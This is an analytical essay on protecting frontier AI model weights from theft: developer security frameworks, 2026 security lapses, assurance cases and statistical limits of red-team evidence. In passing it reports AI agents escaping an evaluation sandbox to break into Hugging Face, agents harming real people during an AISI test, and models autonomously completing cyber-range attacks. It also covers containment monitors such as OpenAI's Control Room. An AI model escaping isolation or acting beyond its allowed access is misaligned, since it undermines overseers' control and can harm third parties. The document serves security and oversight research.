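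The 2026 rewrite of the policy made its security requirements less fixed. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards if it could not show that a model was sufficiently below the relevant danger threshold. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of nine AI companies, explains that Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks and safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

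Under the new policy, Anthropic also does not promise to protect more dangerous models against states. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it promises protections "at least as strong as" its current ASL-3 measures for a future model that could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. It could do more, but it has not committed to stopping an intelligence service. The company also says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", which is candid and probably accurate.

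Anthropic's roadmap replaces some fixed requirements with dated goals. One goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot tell which improvements Anthropic might leave undone. All full-time employees receive the complete version, and a foreign intelligence service could get it by recruiting any one of them.

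### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Models rated High need security controls, and those that reach or are forecast to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, praises this attention to unreleased models but criticizes the details of the extra security as vague or missing.

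Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI then rated the model Critical under the framework and began releasing it in September, with limits on access to its full cyber capabilities.

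The pause is better evidence than a written promise because OpenAI accepted a delay, but it doesn't show how strong the new controls were. The limits on customers' access also do little against theft because, as Thiergart points out, someone who has the weights can remove the safety training.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is easier to compare with outside standards, because it uses RAND's levels. Future of Life Institute sets out the April 2026 version:

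| What the model could do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | SL2+ |
| Accelerate AI research | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | SL4 |

The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 for roughly the kind of model in the table's last row. The highest level in Google DeepMind's framework is therefore one below what the task force thinks necessary against a top-priority operation. Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of specific measures, so an outsider can't use those lists to check whether the company has reached a level. The table shows the security Google DeepMind recommends once a model reaches each point, which may differ from the company's current security.

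Some developers have published much less. According to the institute, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks of their own. The three Chinese companies have signed commitments that call for regular penetration tests, but we can't learn the results of any tests from those commitments.

### Published tests mostly concern misuse

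Developers publish far more about attempts to misuse their models than about attempts to steal them. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with outsiders who had competed for bounties to bypass its biological weapons filters. On 24 combinations of question and filter, the automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contest.

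This result is fairly detailed, but it concerns people who try to trick a model through its normal interface. An intelligence service that copied the weights would bypass the company's filters. Anthropic also credits American and British government testers with improving its safeguards. Their testing adds independent scrutiny, but again mainly of misuse.

The public evidence on weight security consists largely of descriptions of controls. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report devotes about two of its more than 100 pages to the subject. *Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights two of the controls. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. It also limits how much data can leave, but it enforces the limit in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

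Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of it but had not.

### Estimates from outside

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others were far behind. She said none of this had been stated publicly. Her estimate deserves some weight because her task force works with people from the companies, but she gave no method or breakdown that others could check. She was also arguing for more investment in security, and the estimate is now more than a year old.

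*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. The two estimates suggest modest progress, but both are judgments, and the difference between them could easily be error. If the estimates are right, a typical leading developer might stop a criminal syndicate but probably could not stop even a standard operation by a major state.

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. Its reviewers gave Anthropic an overall C-plus, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, but these grades cover 37 indicators, including whistleblowing policies and watermarks. They do not rank the companies' security against theft. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

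*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) is testimony to Congress on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. Meserole said that securing advanced AI "does not require starting from scratch" and listed familiar practices such as access controls, penetration tests, red-teaming and continuous monitoring. This is reasonable advice about where to start, but it is harder to reconcile with the SL5 draft, which calls for chips that nobody yet sells. He gave no figures on how well the forum's members follow these practices.

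### Lapses in 2026

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays Bloomberg's account of the best-known incident. Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at finding software flaws, and had offered it to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

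One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Hackers had taken the information from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

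The group used the model, but nothing in these reports suggests that it copied the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. It also said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before journalists asked.

The online group's access to the model is good evidence that Anthropic had trouble controlling access through its partners. It is weak evidence about how hard the weights would be to steal, because the group included a contractor's employee and did not need to defeat the controls around the weights. For the same reason, David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, was wrong to conclude that if a random online group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". A foreign intelligence service could, however,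 also recruit a contractor's employee and use the model as the group did.

Other lapses were more ordinary. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this series of lapses as a sign of low baseline security. It also mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Anthropic may be prominent on the list partly because journalists watch it closely and it discloses a lot. A developer with no reported lapses could be more careful or could just disclose less.

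Anthropic also found that one of its ASL-3 safeguards, its bioweapon filters, had not been running on all of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company introduced the safeguard, until April 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. The filters protect against misuse rather than theft, but the case shows that a developer can announce a control and not discover for eleven months that some of its traffic bypasses it.

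Misconfigured test environments in 2026 likewise showed that developers and their partners had assumed systems were isolated without verifying it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences that had begun in early April. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Among other changes, Anthropic:

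- reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default
- required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating
- expanded monitoring of its machines

These are sensible measures against an intruder who is already inside. Anthropic set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default nearly a year after it adopted ASL-3, so some of them presumably allowed it until then.

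Anthropic gave no figures that would let outsiders judge the improvement. They cannot tell, for example, whether it cut the number of accounts with permanent access from 500 to 5 or from 500 to 400. Anthropic reported that most teams had met strict criteria for finishing the work by early summer, but did not say what the criteria were.

### Why developers resist heavier controls

The main objection to requiring approvals is that they slow research. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to run an experiment and study the result, and each experiment depends on the one before. She can finish three in a nine-hour day, but only two if each first needs an approval that takes an hour and a half. A company that loses a third of its experiments this way may fall behind a rival that does not require approvals.

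Developers also train models on large shared clusters, where researchers can use whatever chips are free. Dividing a cluster into isolated parts makes theft harder, but it can leave expensive chips idle in one part while people wait in another. Isolation may also hinder safety research, because people who study how a model works need close access to the newest models and sometimes need to extract a lot of data from them.

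Thiergart thought that government security methods suit these companies poorly. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and American security clearances take too long. She thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would be prohibitively costly. Moving everyone next to a data centre in the desert would also be hard, because the engineers don't want to go.

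Anthropic has begun to test some of these objections. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, largely to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the measurements, which may understate the full loss because the prototypes mostly left out physical security.

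Supporters of stronger security can reply that not every experiment needs the strictest controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes protecting the most dangerous internal models first, such as versions without safety training, and asking staff which restrictions they could work under. In the earlier example, if only one experiment in ten needed approval, the researcher would lose about 5 per cent of her output instead of a third.

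Money is also less of an obstacle than time. The essay cites valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $380 billion for Anthropic in February. Anthropic moved engineers and researchers to security and safety work that spring and still released a new model in June, which suggests that a leading developer can withstand a large interruption. But that effort was temporary, and permanent restrictions on research would be a greater burden.

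Competition remains a difficulty even for a company that accepts these replies. Thiergart suggested that governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a given security level. This would offset some of the cost, but officials would need a reliable way to tell which developers had reached that level.

### What silence can mean

No AI developer has publicly shown that it can resist a top-tier intelligence service. There is also no confirmed public case of such a service copying the weights of a leading American company's current model. That could mean that nobody has tried, that the defences worked, or that the victim has not noticed the theft or has not disclosed it.

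AI developers may well be slow to detect a theft of model weights. Anthropic has said that its earliest test incident of 2026 went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The company started looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A model in a test does not try to hide as a spy would, so a careful theft of weights could plausibly go unnoticed for longer.

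Adversarial distillation may also reduce a state's need to steal the weights. Meserole warned Congress about this technique, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The resulting model may be less capable than the original, but the rival can build it without entering the developer's network.

The lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would know by now if one had. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate of theft only to about 35 per cent. These figures are invented, but the real chance of hearing about a theft may well be below 20 per cent, because RAND's experts thought that few state attacks ever became public.

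A developer's silence about security tests is just as hard to interpret. If it has published no results from a test in which people try to steal its model weights, it may never have commissioned one, or it may have failed one badly. It may also have done well and withheld the results because it thought the details would help real attackers.

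## Combining baselines and adversarial tests in one assurance case

To give outsiders better evidence, a developer could write an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system meets a stated security claim, with evidence for each step. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies write "safety cases" to argue that a system is safe enough to operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that AI developers could write them too, either voluntarily or for a regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about such cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

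Some safety arguments for AI models already depend on the weights being secure. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which roughly means secretly working against its developers. The argument assumes that nobody steals the weights.

### A claim that could turn out to be wrong

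The claim "our weights are secure" is too vague to test. A hypothetical developer might instead claim that during 2027, a standard operation by a leading cyber power would have at most a 5 per cent chance of copying the full weights of the developer's best model. This version specifies an attacker (RAND's class of 100 people with a year and up to $10 million), an asset and a period.

It also shows that the developer's claim doesn't cover a top-priority operation, the theft of research ideas, or a rival that trains an imitation on the model's answers. Even so, the claim goes further than some developers' promises, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

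The 5 per cent figure applies to one operation. If three foreign services each tried once, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 14 per cent. A government that cares whether anyone steals the model would want a claim that covers all attempts over the whole year.

The developer then splits the claim into four supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
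|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The required controls exist on every system that holds the weights or can reach them | Audits and automated configuration checks |
| Effectiveness | The controls stop or slow the named attacker | Penetration tests, attack campaigns and analysis of the design |
| Detection | Staff notice a theft and stop it before it finishes | Campaigns that the SOC does not know about |
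| Control of change | The other three claims stay true as systems, staff and attackers change | Automated checks after each change, and repeat tests |

To check coverage, an auditor might compare the developer's list of servers that hold model weights with its purchase records and network traffic, looking for servers missing from the list. Software can then check every hour that each listed server still blocks outgoing traffic. The developer needs both, because audits soon go out of date and the software checks only the servers on the list.

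Penetration testers can examine one control closely, for instance by trying to send data out of a weight server faster than its limit allows. A red team that spends months trying to reach the weights by any permitted route is better at finding small weaknesses that combine into a serious one. If the SOC isn't told about the campaign in advance, the campaign also tests how well the SOC detects attacks.

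Some test campaigns should start with insider access. One might start with an ordinary researcher's laptop and account, and another with the access of a company that maintains the data centre. The people who used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission started with a contractor's access.

Effectiveness and detection support each other, because a thief has to get past the controls and finish before anyone stops him. Suppose the controls and detection each fail against 20 per cent of operations. If the failures are independent, 4 per cent of operations succeed. But one stolen administrator account might let an intruder both open the weight server and switch off its alerts. If this happens in half of the operations that beat the controls, the success rate rises to 12 per cent.

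OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating an attack must be independent of one another. An assurance case should therefore list the accounts and machines that the controls share.

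### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each campaign has the same chance, p, of reaching the weights, and the campaigns are independent. The chance that n campaigns all fail is (1 − p)^n. A cautious reader can ask how large p could be if a completely clean record still had a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians call this value the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four campaigns, the bound is about 53 per cent. An attacker with that success rate would still fail all four campaigns about one time in twenty. The true success rate against the developer's defences may be much lower, but four tests are too few to show it.

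| Campaigns, all without success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The imaginary developer's claim of 5 per cent would need 59 clean campaigns. If each lasted twelve weeks, the shortest attack allowed in European banking tests, running them one after another would take more than 13 years. Running several at once would save time, but the SOC would soon realise it was dealing with testers.

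If the testers broke in once, the developer would need 93 campaigns to support the same bound. In practice it would repair the weakness, and the earlier campaigns would then have tested a slightly different system. The same is true whenever the developer moves its weights to a new cluster. Campaigns by one company are also not fully independent, because its testers share tools and habits.

All of this assumes that the testers are as capable as the real attacker. Suppose half of a foreign service's operations rely on methods that testers may not use, such as bribery, and 40 per cent of those operations succeed. Even if the developer could prove that the other half never succeed, the service would still get the weights in 20 per cent of its operations, and more clean tests would not change that figure.

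### Arguments from design

A claim that a system can resist a top-tier state therefore has to rest mostly on how the system is built. A hardware cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, slows copying equally however many people the attacker has. The developer can test the cap by trying to exceed it, without imitating a foreign intelligence service.

The argument still depends on there being no other connection to the outside, nobody having tampered with the device that enforces the cap, and nobody being able to carry the weights out on a drive. Each premise needs its own evidence, such as an inspection of the cables, an examination of the device, and searches at the door. A sceptical reader can challenge these premises one at a time, which is easier than estimating how a thousand skilled people would fare against the whole company.

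Some of the hardware that would strengthen the assurance case is still a research goal. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. It describes possible hardware protection that would leave an attacker far fewer routes to the weights, including in settings where the protected areas on today's chips are not secure enough. A developer can plan for such hardware, but its 2027 assurance case can count only the protections it has installed.

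### What the law keeps testers from trying

Lawful testers cannot threaten an engineer's relatives, pay him to betray his employer, or secretly alter chips in a supplier's factory, but they can test what would happen after an attacker had done so. A consenting employee could play a recruited insider and try to copy a dummy file as large as the weights, with only a few managers aware of the exercise. With the supplier's consent, the developer could also slip an altered network card into a delivery and see whether its inspectors find it.

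These exercises measure the damage a recruit or an implant could do. They don't show how likely a state is to get one in place, which depends partly on how many people it could approach. Suppose a foreign service has a 1 per cent chance each year of recruiting any given person, independently of the others:

| People with access | Chance of recruiting at least one | Chance of recruiting at least two |
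|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |

In an invented example, a developer cuts access from 50 people to 5 and requires two of them to approve any copying. The chance that an intelligence service has recruited enough insiders to make a copy falls from 39 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This assumes that each person is recruited independently, which is doubtful, because a service that has recruited one engineer can ask him which colleagues are in debt. But no red team could produce this kind of evidence, and it rests on numbers an auditor can count, namely the people with access and the approvals required.

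Testers also need permission from everyone whose systems they attack. A cloud provider may refuse, and employees' home computers may be off limits. The assurance case should list routes through these systems as untested, so that readers don't assume the testers tried them and found them closed.

Government teams like those RAND suggested could supply some of what private testers lack. But an agency that uses an undisclosed software flaw for its own spying has a reason not to use it in a test, because the developer might discover the flaw and have it fixed. The agency could instead ask the developer to give the agency's testers the access that the flaw would have provided. The developer would then learn what happens after such a break-in without the agency revealing the flaw.

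### From a finding to a better baseline

When testers succeed, the developer should work out which part of the case was wrong. Suppose the testers find a password stored in readable form that opens a server holding model weights. If the baseline already banned storing passwords this way, the coverage claim was false, and the developer should search every machine for others. If the baseline had no such rule, it needs one. If an alert fired and nobody read it, the fault is in detection, which a new password rule would not fix. If the ban lapsed during a software upgrade, change control failed.

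After the repair, a different team should try again by a different route. Findings might also justify dropping a control that never seems to hinder the testers, which would keep the baseline from growing forever. The developer should drop controls cautiously, because a control might be discouraging methods the testers never tried.

Tests can still become a formality if the rules for them are loose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in American crime laboratories, which use software to interpret mixtures of DNA. A published standard tells each laboratory how to test the software before using it in criminal cases. The paper examined five test reports, all of which could be read as meeting the standard's formal requirements but fell short of its goals. For example, the standard was meant to make laboratories limit the software's use wherever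 it performed badly, but the laboratories avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits.

Jin and colleagues blamed undefined terms and requirements that only told laboratories to "address" or "consider" a subject. They recommended stating the desired outcome of each stage of a test, the minimum work it involves and who must do it. They also wanted people who don't use the standard to help write it, because users tend to ask for flexibility. For weight security, this advice would rule out a requirement to "consider insider threats". A better requirement would have the developer give testers a researcher's account for twelve weeks and report how close the testers came to reaching the weights.

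If managers get a bonus when a test campaign finds no problems, they will want weaker testers and a narrower scope. A developer could instead pay testers more for serious findings and judge managers by how quickly and thoroughly they fix the problems found.

### AI models as attackers and testers

The cost of testing has begun to fall sharply because AI models can now carry out long attacks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks.

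In one AISI range, called The Last Ones, the attacker has to steal data from a protected database on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which scorers group into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The range was a fairly easy target because it had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alerts (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*).

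AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the range's defences, which included automated protection on each computer and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

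On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
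| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's caveats are substantial. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The range had no SOC, and its software lacked recent security updates. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored logins because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models only had to recover one administrator's scrambled password. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that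 the range may be more secure than many real networks.

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to break in, the network would have had a clean record, and 59 clean runs would have appeared to support a bound of 5 per cent on an attacker's success rate. But two newer models broke in on every run they finished. By the same formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts put its success rate very probably above 78 per cent. In an assurance case, a clean record against one attacker is therefore weak evidence about the next, even after hundreds of tests.

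The result also affects which attackers a claim should name. In RAND's scale, a lone professional attacker has up to $10,000, which would pay for 59 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price. The safeguards on OpenAI's public models would hinder this attacker, who would need a similarly capable model without them. A well-resourced attacker could get one by stealing its weights. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that attackers also need less skill than before. A developer that classifies its likely attackers by budget should reassess at least once a year what each budget can buy.

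Developers can use the same models to test themselves. Meserole told Congress that AI systems could act as "friendly attackers" that find weaknesses before real attackers do, and that evaluations should reflect realistic threats. A run costs about $170, so a developer could attack a copy of its network every night and after every important change. That would greatly strengthen the evidence for control of change, which yearly human campaigns can barely provide. However, runs by one model share its blind spots, and a copy of the network leaves out human weaknesses such as tired analysts and bribed engineers. Developers would still need human testers to cover these gaps, and RAND's researchers also recommend ranges with active defenders.

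OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes continuous testing of this kind. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet from its training systems, cross security boundaries, and contact other models they are supposed to be isolated from. Unlike these models, a thief first has to break in, but both have to find a path from the cluster to the outside world.

Automated attackers can also cause harm. AISI gave some agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, as a real attacker would have, and a few of them acted against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor runs live and reconsidered how it designs them. A developer that runs such agents near its real weights could cause the theft it wants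 to prevent, so dummy weights are safer. The developer also has to clean up after each run, since RAND's researchers saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has begun to apply the safety-case method to the related problem of containing its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

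OpenAI's proposal has three technical parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. For containment, OpenAI wants developers to repeatedly attack their own isolated environments and the surrounding infrastructure, using versions of the model saved during training. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

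The review process described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, could suit a weight-security case almost unchanged. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which those responsible for the training run must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. The developer must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone discovers a new flaw that could invalidate it.

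In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it built a system called Control Room to enforce part of the process. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Staff or an automated monitor can stop a task within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models. Control Room restricts what AI models do and would not stop a person copying files, but a developer could apply the same principle to weights by blocking their export from any server whose assurance case had lapsed.

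The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. But he worried that it relied on a list of separate measures, and doubted that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The same doubt applies to weight security, because a developer could have the dissent, the vetoes and the audit and still lack an argument that together they would stop the attacker it named.

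Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that every developer be required to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass set capability thresholds. They did not specify who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Bias, secrecy and a thief who adapts

People who write an assurance case know what conclusion their employer wants, so they may collect the evidence that supports it and explain away the rest (confirmation bias). A written dissent helps, but a colleague who wants a promotion may soften their criticism, while an outsider has less to lose. A developer could also write down, before each test campaign, which results would show that the claim is false. For example, if testers then reached a server that stores model weights unnoticed, the developer could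 not decide afterward that the server had never been important.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine the company from inside. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI's safeguards work, and none appears to test how hard it would be to steal the model weights.

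Their terms do suggest an answer to the second objection, that a good assurance case would show thieves how to steal the weights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A developer could use similar terms for weight security. It could publish the claim, the number and kind of tests, the untested routes and the assessors' verdict, and show the network maps and attack paths only to assessors who need them. Outsiders would still have to trust the assessors, and a foreign intelligence service would have a reason to break into their offices.

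A further objection is that a security case is harder to support than an aviation safety case. An intelligence service might read the case and look for what engineers missed, a problem that does not arise with metal fatigue. Engineers can also estimate probabilities from thousands of similar flights, but state operations are too rare for this. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 5 per cent, and to give it only with the assumptions that produced it. The developer can also give the case an expiry date and list the events that would end it sooner, such as a new model breaking into a network that the old one could not enter.

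The assurance case could easily become another binder of paperwork, like the 2,000 pages the State Department once produced for a single system, especially if a regulator asks for the document and never questions it. Linking the coverage claims to live configuration data would keep some pages current automatically. The premises about people are harder to keep current because scanners can't detect, for example, that an engineer with access to the weights has run into debt.
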